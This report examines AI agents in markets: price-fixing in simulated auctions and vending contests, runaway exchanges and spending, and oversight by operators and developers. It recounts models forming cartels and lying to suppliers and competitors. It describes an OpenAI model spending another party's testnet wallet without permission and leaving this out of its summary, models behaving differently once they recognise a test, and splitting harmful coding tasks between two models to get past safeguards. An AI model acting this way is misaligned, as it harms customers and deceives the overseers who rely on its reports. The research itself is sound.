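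The researchers ran their first experiments in December 2023 and January 2024, when GPT-4 was the best of the models they tried at pricing for a monopolist. An August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results still hold with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The results also hold when demand is noisy, when one seller's product is more popular, and when the two sellers use different pricing programs. The researchers found similar behaviour in auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

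The main experiment makes tacit collusion fairly easy, though. There are only two sellers, each sees the other's price after every period, costs never change, and no new competitor can enter. If ten caterers' agents quoted prices privately, a rival's price cut would be harder to notice and respond to.

The experiment uses a formula instead of buying agents to determine who buys what, so tacit collusion doesn't require agents on both sides of the market. It could happen among ordinary online shops if each let an agent set its prices.

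Sellers can also collude by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model firms chose how much of several products to supply. Without exchanging messages, the firms came to specialise in different products, so each faced less competition. Comparing prices for the same product could miss this, because one firm would be selling most of that product.

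*Institutional AI* also cites work by Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion" between a platform and its sellers. The platform might learn which position on a page buying agents favour, while sellers learn which descriptions the agents favour. Without any agreement, each would exploit the agents' biases for its own benefit, and together they could cost customers more than either would alone.

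### Auctions with a chat channel

Selling agents can collude explicitly when they can send each other messages. In one series of simulated auctions, three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds. Each was instructed to maximise its total profit. The agents could send private messages to any agent that accepted them, but they did not have to, and their instructions did not suggest coordinating.

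Each trade took place at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. Suppose a seller's cost is $40 and a buyer bids $90. If the seller asks $40, the price is $65. If it asks $60, the price is $75. A seller that asks more risks losing the buyer to a seller that asks less, unless all three sellers agree to ask at least $60.

Models from every major developer tried to collude. One seller proposed that all three sellers ask $63 in the next round and not undercut each other. Others arranged to take turns winning the best trades, or told a competitor to sit out a round. OpenAI's o3 graded the transcripts for illegal conduct on a ten-point scale. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for an early version of Grok 3 to 75% for Grok 4. It was 51% for o3 itself, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4, which ran without its reasoning mode.

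The messages leave little doubt that the models tried to fix prices. The percentages are less reliable, because they depend on how one model graded what is illegal. When the experimenters stopped sellers from writing to each other, the grader still gave high scores to a seller and a buyer who had agreed on an exact bid and asking price. In most markets that would be ordinary bargaining, although in an auction it may shut out other traders. The percentages also don't measure how much prices rose compared with the same auction without messages.

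The instructions may have encouraged some of this conduct. They described each agent as purely an execution algorithm, with another system handling risk checks. This could reasonably be read to mean that someone else was responsible for keeping the agent's trades legal.

### Vending machines on the same street

Andon Labs, a startup in San Francisco, has repeatedly tested selling agents over longer periods. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. It is told that only its balance at the end of the year counts. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location. They can write to each other, trade and send money, but each gets its own score.

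The Arena's simulated customers almost always choose the cheapest option. This makes price competition intense and gives sellers a strong reason to agree not to compete.

In a simulation in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel, a group of sellers that agree on prices. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3 and that Claude congratulated itself on its "pricing coordination". Claude also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, denied this months later, and sold chocolate bars at a high markup to competitors who were desperate for stock. According to Claude World, Andon Labs was not particularly concerned, because this was a simulation, but it saw a possible safety problem as developers train models more to achieve goals and less to be helpful assistants.

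Claude Opus 4.8, tested in May, fixed prices less often than earlier models and showed none of their other deceptive behaviour. But in one case it agreed to coordinate and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It also threatened a price war against competitors who didn't keep to agreed prices.

Before agreeing, Opus 4.8 considered whether a competitor might report it for collusion. It decided that the simulation's rules did not forbid coordination and went ahead. Another time, it turned down a similar deal as risky and probably against the rules. A seller that refuses only because it fears punishment may collude when it expects none. Andon Labs contrasts Opus 4.8 with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused to collude on ethical grounds.

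In June, Andon Labs put Claude Fable 5 in the Arena with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Across five games, Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted some of its proposals, and GPT-5.5 accepted none, although it had joined cartels in an earlier round against Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds results from other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time.

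Fable 5 wrote about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude. The share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high. In one run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

Colluding did not make Fable 5 a winner. It finished behind both competitors in the Arena.

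### A floor of $2.15

In July, Claude Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot AI. According to Inc. Russia, the sellers were paying $1.50 for a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched the $2.14 price the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulation's management and asked it to penalise or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking an agreement that GPT-5.6 Sol had broken first. Management accepted complaints throughout the test but never acted on them.

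Such an agreement is fragile because a seller can earn more by slightly undercutting the others. If we assume that customers buy 90 bottles a day (an illustrative figure, not one from the test), three sellers who keep to $2.15 and split the sales equally each sell 30 bottles at a profit of 65 cents and earn $19.50. If one charges $2.14 and takes every customer, it sells 90 bottles at a profit of 64 cents and earns $57.60.

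Suppose the others respond to the price cut the next day by lowering their own prices to cost, so nobody makes a profit from then on. If a seller values a dollar of profit tomorrow at w dollars today, keeping to the agreement is worth $19.50 / (1 − w) in total. The cartel holds if this is at least the $57.60 the seller would make by undercutting, which requires a w of about 0.66 or more.

The threshold changes with the market:

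| Situation | Lowest w at which the cartel holds |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 0.49 |
| Three sellers | 0.66 |
| Three sellers, who take two days to respond | 0.81 |
| Ten sellers | 0.90 |

An agent that cares only about its year-end balance has little reason to prefer a dollar today to a dollar tomorrow, so its w should be close to 1 for most of the year. By this calculation, three vending agents should have kept their agreement until near the end. They broke it earlier, probably because the punishment was much weaker than the calculation assumes.

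Opus 5 matched the $2.14 price, but the threat of a matching cut was too weak to sustain a cartel. If Kimi K3 had also matched it and prices had stayed there, GPT-5.6 Sol would have earned $19.20 a day instead of $19.50. It would have gained $38.10 on the day of the cut and lost 30 cents on each later day, so it would have taken 127 days to lose what it had gained.

The broken agreement did little for customers, who still paid 64 cents more than the seller's cost for a bottle. If the sellers kept undercutting each other by a cent a day, the price would take another 64 days to fall to cost. The number of broken agreements is therefore a poor measure of whether a market became competitive.

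This calculation assumes that every customer notices a one-cent difference, which may not hold if customers use buying agents. Suppose many of them use agents that accept the first suitable offer, so the seller that cuts its price gains only 20 bottles from its competitors. It sells 50 bottles and earns $32, and the cartel now holds if w is about 0.39 or more. First-offer bias could therefore make price-fixing easier to sustain, while agents that compare every price would make a one-cent cut more profitable. This is only a prediction, because none of these experiments tests colluding sellers with real buying agents.

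Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games. It broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. It tried to divide up product categories as well as set minimum prices, and sometimes planned to break a promise while making it. It also sold goods wholesale to its competitors at a discount, on condition that they charge the retail prices it chose. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model recognised at one point that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later moved towards similar coordination.

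### Balances in the Arena and alone

Some reports of the July test confuse two scores. For example, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says Opus 5 finished the competition with the highest average balance, $11,182. Opus 5 earned that amount when it ran a machine alone, with no competitors to collude with. It came second in the Arena with about $7,000, according to TechFeed.

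| Model | Arena games | Average balance in the Arena | Average balance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | about $7,400 | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | about $7,000 | $11,182 |
| Kimi K3 | July | about $3,200 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | $10,530 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $8,094 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $7,930 | $10,537 |

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of the three models colluded in the September round. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, a sharp change from Opus 5 two months earlier.

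The three sellers nevertheless made more money in total than July's did, about $26,550 compared with $17,600, so a high balance in the Arena is not evidence of price-fixing. The comparison doesn't show that cartels are unprofitable, because the models were different and balances also depend on how well a seller negotiates with suppliers and keeps its machine stocked. Calculating the index of collusion would require knowing what the same sellers would have earned under competition and under a single owner.

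All three September models refused to collude but still lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. Grok 4.7 also lied to competitors. A business that tested its agent only for price-fixing could miss these lies.

Four games are also too few to show that these models never collude. A model that colluded in 30% of games would collude in none of four games about a quarter of the time. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals are better evidence because they show what it did when it thought of colluding, but refusals within the same game may all follow from one early decision.

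### How far the simulations resemble real markets

All these agents were told to pursue profit, as most agents that set prices for a business would be. But a careful employer would also tell them to obey competition law, and the experiments unrealistically omitted this rule. Repeating them with the rule would test its effect, but the auction experimenters left that for later work. The rule might prevent open agreements, since a model can recognise a message that proposes a minimum price. It would probably do less to prevent tacit collusion, because an agent that avoids price cuts may not recognise this as collusion.

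The message channel matters for the same reason. Competing shops don't normally give their pricing software a private way to write to each other. But an agent that can email suppliers and customers can often reach a competitor too, unless the business deliberately blocks it. Fish and colleagues' results don't depend on a message channel, so they are harder to dismiss as a product of the test.

The lack of enforcement probably made explicit collusion more common. Arena's management never punished anyone, and Opus 4.8's reasoning suggests that the chance of punishment affects what some models do. But stronger enforcement might push agents towards forms of collusion that are harder to detect. Andon Labs noticed that Fable 5 was willing to lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it. The company speculates that what the model refuses to do may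 depend on how easily others could detect an act, not on how much harm it would do. It also warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

It is harder to judge how the models' awareness of being tested affected the results. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because customers were part of the simulation. A model that thinks this way might collude in a simulation but refuse to in a real shop, while another might behave well because it suspects that someone is checking. In November, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2, running a vending machine alone, recognised the test and remembered details from the paper that describes it. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It ranked twelfth, partly because it placed small orders and bargained weakly.

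Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson accepts that the models knew they were in a simulation, and the company treats the results as observations rather than a firm basis for ranking models. But Inc. Russia reports that Petersson does not think the artificial setting is a reason to ignore the results. He argues that people can usually tell a game from real life, and that nobody has shown that current models reliably can.

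None of these studies documents price-fixing among language-model agents in a live market. Anthropic's Project Deal involved real goods, but its sellers mostly offered different second-hand items, so they had little reason to agree on prices. Some businesses already use language models for pricing. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. They cite these companies as evidence of adoption, not of collusion.

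Fish and colleagues also cite Adams and colleagues (2026), who found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted any kind of AI pricing. Collusion could explain this pattern, but so could software that better estimates what customers will pay, or growing firms being more likely to adopt AI. To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need to know how competing sellers responded when one of them cut its price. Researchers can reset a simulated market and repeat the cut, but in a real market they have to wait for a seller to cut its price and rule out other causes, such as a change in costs.

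## Whether exchanges between agents run out of control

In a runaway exchange, automated parties keep trading, messaging or changing prices although none of the people or firms behind them wants this. Each action sets off the next, and nothing stops the process. Price-fixing is different because it can make money for the sellers. The circular x402 payments on Base weren't runaway exchanges either, because operators arranged them.

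| Form | What keeps it going | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A loop of messages or purchases | Each message calls for a reply, or an agent repeats an order because it can't tell that the first one worked | A limit on messages or orders, or a total budget |
| A price spiral | Each seller sets its price as a multiple of the other's | A fixed highest or lowest price at either seller |
| Many agents making the same move at once | Agents respond alike to the same information, and their moves change that information for the next round | Differences between agents, random delays, or limits on how many orders a seller accepts |

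### A $23 million book about flies

The best-documented price spiral happened in 2011, long before language models could set prices. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, needed another copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies on Amazon started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen watched the two prices rise and worked out the rules behind them (*Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, 2011). Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

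Profnath's rule makes sense for a seller that wants to slightly undercut its competitor. Eisen suspected that bordeebook needed a markup because it did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one. Either rule would have been harmless if the other seller had kept its price fixed, but the two rules together multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. A $100 book would cost about $1,080 after 10 rounds and $11,600 after 20, and would pass $1 million after 39.

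The recorded prices fit this closely. Bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57 on the second day Eisen looked, and eight more rounds bring it almost exactly to the peak of $23,698,655.93, on 18 April. The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) attributes the end of the price rise to profnath noticing it. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. If both sellers had kept their old rules after that, the price would have passed $23 million again in 51 days.

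A seller that charges too much normally loses customers and lowers its price. These programs based their prices only on each other's, so the lack of sales had no effect. A price ceiling on one program would have stopped both. If bordeebook had never listed a book above $500, profnath would have settled at $499.15.

Prices rise without limit if the product of the two sellers' multipliers is above 1, and fall if it is below 1. If both sellers had undercut each other by 0.17%, as profnath did, prices would have fallen by about 0.34% a round until one seller reached its minimum price.

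Language-model agents have not yet produced a documented spiral of this kind. A spiral needs responses that grow, but in Fish and colleagues' simulated market, agents' responses to each other's price changes faded. A language model might also flag $23 million as too high a price for a textbook, but it would have no chance to do so if a business used it to write a simple pricing rule and then left the rule to run by itself.

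### Conversations that don't end

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, provides the clearest case of commercial agents talking on and on. In the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave the shop agent, Claudius, a manager called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model. The two discussed business in a Slack channel.

Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had chatted all night and moved on from sales to "eternal transcendence". According to one of the messages, the exchange had lasted 12 hours and 47 minutes. Each agent answered praise with stronger praise, and neither had a reason to stop. Anthropic compares this to a drift towards spiritual themes it had already described in Claude 4. Firmer instructions eventually solved the problem.

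Claudius could not make payments, so a person had to check every purchase, and the conversations alone could not empty the shop's bank account. The episode is good first-hand evidence that two agents can keep each other talking, but it provides little evidence about whether they would also prompt each other to keep buying.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes four deliberate attempts to trap agents in a loop:

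- The researchers asked one agent to keep checking its files until nothing changed. It stopped after about three minutes.
- They asked it to update a file and also watch that file for changes. It started two small programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete.
- They had it compare notes with a second agent, which began mistaking its own messages for those of a twin. That agent sorted out the confusion and ended the conversation after about six minutes.
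- They told both agents to answer every message from the other with a thought and a further question. The conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (here, the pieces of text by which AI companies charge, not payment tokens).

In two of the researchers' four attempts to cause a loop, the exchange ended on its own. The nine-day conversation followed an explicit instruction to keep replying, but that instruction did not come from the agents' owner, who was paying for the conversation. During it, the agents also started a new project, designing a procedure for coordinating with each other.

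The researchers got the idea from a false alarm. Two agents had seemed unable to stop replying to each other, and their worried owner took one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Someone who had seen only the chat log could have reported a runaway exchange.

### Agents that run up bills

There is less evidence of uncontrolled buying. Bansal and colleagues read seven Magentic Marketplace trials by hand and noticed that the larger Qwen3 model sometimes bought excessively, without any criteria for choosing. They also saw it give up before paying. This looks like a weak model losing track of its task. Their description doesn't suggest that the sellers' replies caused the extra purchases.

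Larger sums appear in stories about the cost of running agents. Many of these stories have no identifiable source, but a few come from people who ran the agent or saw what it did.

The most expensive case is from May 2026. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that asked to join DN42, a network run by hobbyists, to scan it. According to InfoQ (2026), the operator had given the agent a deadline and full access to an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours and reported a bill of $6,531.30, or roughly $270 an hour. Lan Tian, a network engineer, followed the episode closely, but the amount is the operator's own claim. Logan Kelly notes on the blog of the software company Waxell that outsiders can't readily check the original messages either.

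Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* that the software company Maxio lost $1,000 in tokens and that its chief executive, Branden Jenkins, caught the agent himself.

Smaller bills can come from ordinary settings. Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars* cites a user whose copy of OpenClaw, a free program that turns a computer into an AI agent, checked for tasks every half hour. Each check sent 120,000 tokens to an expensive model and cost about $0.75, so 25 checks overnight came to $18.75. The German magazine c't spent more than $100 in a day while testing the same program. The article's estimate of over $380 a day deserves little weight because it is extrapolated from Reddit users' reports of half an hour's use.

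A large bill doesn't always mean that something went wrong. Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson* describes a week with OpenClaw that cost over $400 because the agent was busy and ran on an expensive model.

The cost of a conversation also grows faster than its length. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) explains that the agent reloads its settings, its memory and the whole conversation each time. If every message adds 200 tokens and the agent rereads everything before it replies, then at the price in the overnight example, 100 messages would cost about $6. Unless the program shortens the history, 1,000 messages would cost about $626, roughly a hundred times as much. The 60,000 tokens in the nine-day conversation would have cost only about 38 cents at that price, so a loop's duration is a poor guide to its cost.

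The sellers in these accounts were cloud and AI companies that charge posted prices and fill as many requests as they receive. No other agent's replies kept the spending going. The agents that people already use can therefore cause runaway spending even when the seller isn't an agent.

### The borrowed wallet

The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's own report of an incident described in several October 2026 headlines as an agent stealing cryptocurrency to finish a task. On 26 June, an internal model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. To finish, it had to publish code on a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, which charges a fee in test tokens with no market value.

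OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from any wallet it found. After failing to get free test tokens, the model looked for wallets whose keys it could work out from publicly known phrases, checked 362 addresses, and used one that held enough.

Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the model asking whether this was ethical, then deciding that the funds were "effectively abandoned". The model's final summary left out where the tokens had come from. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent*, the model moved no tokens to another wallet, and the account paid only the network fees. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* notes that OpenAI redacted the amount and that the wallet's owner remains unidentified.

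This was one agent exceeding its authority rather than a runaway exchange, because no other party's response to the payment led to further payments, and the spending ended with the task. In one respect it is more troubling than a loop, because the agent spent money even though its budget was effectively zero. A limit on an agent's own wallet can't prevent it from using someone else's. OpenAI responded by restricting live internet access and extending its monitoring.

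### When every agent makes the same move

Agents can also cause trouble without exchanging messages, if many of them react to the same information in the same way. Suppose 1,000 route-planning agents, each guiding one car, buy travel times for two roads. Road A takes 10 minutes when empty and road B takes 12, and every 100 cars on a road add a minute. All the agents choose A, which then takes 20 minutes. They check again, see that B takes 12, and all switch to B, which then takes 22. With 600 cars on A and 400 on B, both roads would take 16 minutes. If only a tenth of the cars on the slower road switched after each update, traffic would settle near that split.

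First-offer bias is the closest thing to experimental evidence that exchanges between agents can run out of control. It appeared in several companies' models, so one restaurant that replies quickly could attract customers using any of them. But Bansal and colleagues used a static market, in which neither the agents nor the businesses had to adapt to earlier outcomes. Their experiment could show that agents share a bias, but not whether a rush to one business would reinforce itself.

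Differences between models, such as those in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, might keep customers from all acting alike, but customers who use the same model would still tend to do so.

### Why a lack of cases proves little

None of these cases is a runaway exchange between a buying agent and a selling agent in a live market. That is only somewhat reassuring, because there aren't many exchanges between such agents yet. Most sellers still post their prices, and many consumer products ask the customer to confirm each purchase, which interrupts a loop before it can start. The large number of x402 payments is weak evidence that these exchanges are common, since many of the payments came from ordinary scripts or moved money within one operator's wallets.

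Runaway exchanges could still be a problem even if none appeared in a moderately sized sample. If none of 1,000 independent exchanges ran out of control, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a million exchanges a day, that rate would mean about 3,000 runaways a day.

Some cases probably go unreported. A loop that costs 38 cents may go unnoticed, and a company that loses more has little reason to publicize it. OpenAI took 91 days to discover the wallet incident on its own systems. The lack of reported cases and the attempts in *Agents of Chaos* that ended by themselves both suggest that agents don't usually run out of control as soon as they meet, but they can't rule out a rare failure that would matter at much higher volumes.

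### How well different limits work

Suppose a customer lets an agent buy things without asking first. A fault makes it order the same $48 teapot every minute from midnight until the customer wakes at eight and stops it.

| Limit | Teapots bought | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|
| At most $50 per purchase | 480 | $23,040 |
| Only this teapot, from this shop | 480 | $23,040 |
| A total budget of $400 | 8 | $384 |
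| An alert at $100 that arrives a day late | 480 | $23,040 |
| Human approval for every purchase | 0 | $0 |

A cap per purchase doesn't stop a loop of repeated orders, because each order is within the cap. Constraints on the product and shop fail for the same reason, unless the companies involved also enforce AP2's rule against reusing a mandate after a successful order. The most a loop can spend is the lesser of the total budget and the cap per purchase × purchases per hour × hours until someone stops it. A total budget limits spending to the same amount however fast the agent works. The $400 advertising budget in the Mastercard demonstration that Roberts describes is such a limit.

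Low prices also limit the damage. An agent that made three $0.001 payments every second for the same eight hours would spend $86.40.

Human approval works best in this example because the loop stalls at the first unanswered request. But it is impractical for thousands of tiny payments. Asking a second agent to approve purchases would be faster, but Project Vend gives little reason to trust one. Its manager agent, Seymour Cash, refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times that number. It also supported an onion contract that would have broken American law, until an employee stepped in. Anthropic thinks the manager shared many of the shop agent's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

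A wallet budget doesn't limit the cost of running the agent, which AI and cloud companies bill separately, so Notebookcheck also recommends a hard spending limit with the AI provider. An alert is less effective because it can arrive too late. InfoQ puts the delay in cloud billing alerts at roughly a day, and the DN42 agent ran up its whole bill within that time. Kelly writes that AWS updates its budget figures up to three times a day, but at $270 an hour, even an eight-hour delay would cost about $2,200.

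Limits on individual buyers do less to prevent the other forms of runaway exchange. A maximum price would stop an agent from buying the $23 million book, but the two sellers would keep raising their prices. A thousand agents, each within its $400 budget, could still send one caterer $400,000 in orders within a minute.

In June 2026, researchers cited by The Paypers recommended emergency shutdown mechanisms for agents with cryptocurrency wallets. These could stop a loop that got past every other limit, but only after a person or a monitoring program noticed it.

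## Oversight by market operators, AI developers and competition authorities

A customer who sets a spending limit still can't tell whether their agent ignored a better offer, or whether every caterer in town has settled on $24 a head. Others are better placed to find out, because a market operator sees all the offers, an AI developer can test a model before thousands of businesses use it, and a competition authority can demand a company's records.

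### Rules a market could set

If agents tend to take the first offer, a market operator could collect offers for a fixed time and deliver them together. With a ten-second wait, a buying agent would see a fast restaurant's $24 offer and a slower one's $18 offer at once, and the faster restaurant would gain nothing from its speed. The operator would also have to hide each offer from the other sellers until the time was up. Otherwise the cheaper restaurant could wait, see the $24 offer and offer $23.99 instead of $18. A ten-second wait would be fine for a lunch order but too long for a traffic lookup. The rule is still a proposal, since offers in Microsoft's test market arrived one at a time.

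Agents also favour products in certain positions on a page. An operator could shuffle the order for each customer so that every product gets its share of the good positions. This is fairer to sellers but does little for the individual customer, whose agent may still pick a product because of its position. Allouah and colleagues shuffled products to measure the bias and did not test shuffling as a remedy. A platform that sells its top positions would also lose money by shuffling them.

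A market operator can go further and decide who deals with whom. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested this in markets without prices, such as school admissions. Five agents applied for places and five offered one place each. In some trials, the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds. In others, each applicant submitted one ranked list and a fixed rule assigned the places.

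Under one of these rules, deferred acceptance, every applicant applies to its first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice, and this repeats until no one is rejected. The result should be stable, meaning that no applicant and school would both prefer each other to the match they got. With GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rule gave stable results in at least 86% of trials in every setting. Free negotiation between randomly paired agents never gave stable results in more than 60% of trials. Negotiation did better when applicants chose whom to talk to, and in a few settings its results were stable almost every time.

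The agents nearly always submitted their true preferences under deferred acceptance, more often than people do in similar experiments. But GPT-5.2 was less truthful when the same problem was described as a job market, so an operator would need to test the wording of its rules too. The study supports collecting choices before settling them, though it doesn't show what would happen with prices or with sellers who lie.

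For lies about quality, the best-tested remedy is still the deposit from the TruthMarketTwin simulation.

### Eight versions of one market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) compared several ways of stopping agents from cheating each other. Its market had 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3 and told to maximise their own gain with no loyalty to anyone. Each agent could make one of three goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it made and gained 3 points for each unit it consumed of the other two goods, so the agents had to barter. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

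Each version ran for 200 rounds. After round 50, the researchers added four programs that always cheated. They added four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150, so cheaters made up nearly half the market by the end. Agents could send messages in every version. The scores below are points per honest agent.

| Version | How it works | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 151–200 | All 200 rounds |
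|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | If both traders use the mediator, neither can withhold goods | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents can drop contacts and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator | Repeated cheating leads to warnings, fines and suspension | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No formal rule | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Breaking a signed contract costs 6 points | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
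| Public reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A complaint costs 1 point, and a guilty trader pays 5 | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Private punishment | An agent can spend 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Four of the seven formal rules did worse than messages alone. Ng and Shen's market without formal rules kept working even when nearly half the traders were cheats, although they assume that self-interested agents without such rules come to cheat each other.

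Contracts did surprisingly badly. Agents rejected many proposals or let them lapse, and they broke 21% of the contracts that came due. They completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the messages-only version. But honest agents gained only 7% less, so the number of trades is a poor measure of how well a market works.

Mediation ranked first in every period, and its lead over messages alone grew from 41 points in the first 50 rounds to 124 in the last 50. Ng and Shen then replaced the fixed cheats with language-model saboteurs and rewrote their instructions six times. Under the strongest version, the saboteurs told honest agents that their partners were secretly giving better deals to someone else and flooded them with false offers, which reduced the honest agents' score by 13%.

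The weakest version raised the score by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that these clumsy saboteurs acted as extra trading partners. That is possible, but they ran each version only once, and chance could produce differences of this size, so the small gaps in the middle of the table mean little. Mediation's first-place result is more believable, but it needs to be repeated with other models. Ng and Shen also didn't run the strongest attack on the market without a mediator, so they can't tell how much the mediator helped against it.

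Escrow is the nearest thing to this mediator in an ordinary market. It works well for a data file, which a program can check. Like a deposit, it works less well for claims that are hard to verify.

None of these versions tests a remedy for price-fixing, because sellers in a cartel can deliver everything they promise. Enforceable contracts could make price-fixing worse if sellers used them to bind each other to a minimum price, so an operator should enforce contracts only between buyers and sellers. *Institutional AI* proposed the automatic regulator for collusion between sellers, but Ng and Shen's version checked only for cheating and low production, not prices.

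Some research supports two other measures. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) cites Keppo and colleagues (2026), who found that having more agents, of more varied kinds, can reduce the risk of collusion. An operator could therefore admit more sellers and avoid supplying them all with the same agent. Cartea and colleagues (2022) found that making sellers choose from more widely spaced prices can obstruct collusion between simpler algorithms. I would not count on wider spacing for the vending machines, because a seller would then have to cut its price by more than a cent to undercut its rivals.

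### What developers test for

A developer safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for automated AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and models that might undermine human control.

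None of these 2025 versions had a threshold for harm to markets or harm from many agents interacting, though later versions may differ. A company could still report price-fixing by a new model in its system card, the document the company publishes about the model and its tests, but under those thresholds the result would not by itself have delayed a release. Most of the detailed results on price-fixing have come from Andon Labs, an outside tester.

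*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing models one at a time misses some dangers. It describes an experiment that paired a capable model, Claude 3 Opus, with a weaker one whose safeguards had been removed. Each model alone produced the requested vulnerable computer code less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave the difficult but harmless parts of the job to Claude and the harmful parts to the other model, the two together produced it 43% of the time.

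Something similar can happen in a market where every agent faithfully serves its principal. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which began using pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose by 9% at stations with competitors, and by 28% where there were only two rivals. The case is valuable because the prices were real, although the algorithms were not language models. Testing one station's software would not have revealed the problem, since raising a price is often sensible.

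Hammond and colleagues therefore want tests with several agents, longer simulations, and checks on how well those simulations match real use. They admit that this is difficult, because developers might have to test their models against each other's. Developers may resist this for commercial reasons, and governments may need to bring them together.

There is still a good case for leaving markets out of the frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 version defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A cartel that overcharged by $6 per lunch would have to sell about 33 billion lunches to do $200 billion of damage. Courts can also order compensation for an overcharge, but not for an epidemic. A developer seldom knows which of its customers compete, or whether $24 is a high price for lunch in a particular town. The businesses know both, and competition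 law already applies to them.

This is a persuasive argument against withholding a model for fixing prices in a simulation, but a much weaker one against running the simulation. A developer can change how a model behaves at every shop that uses it, and the sharp difference between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in Andon Labs' tests suggests this behaviour can change quickly. The experiment with split tasks also concerns cyberattacks, which the frameworks already cover, so there is reason to test groups of agents regardless of one's views on markets.

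### Why an agreement is easier to reach

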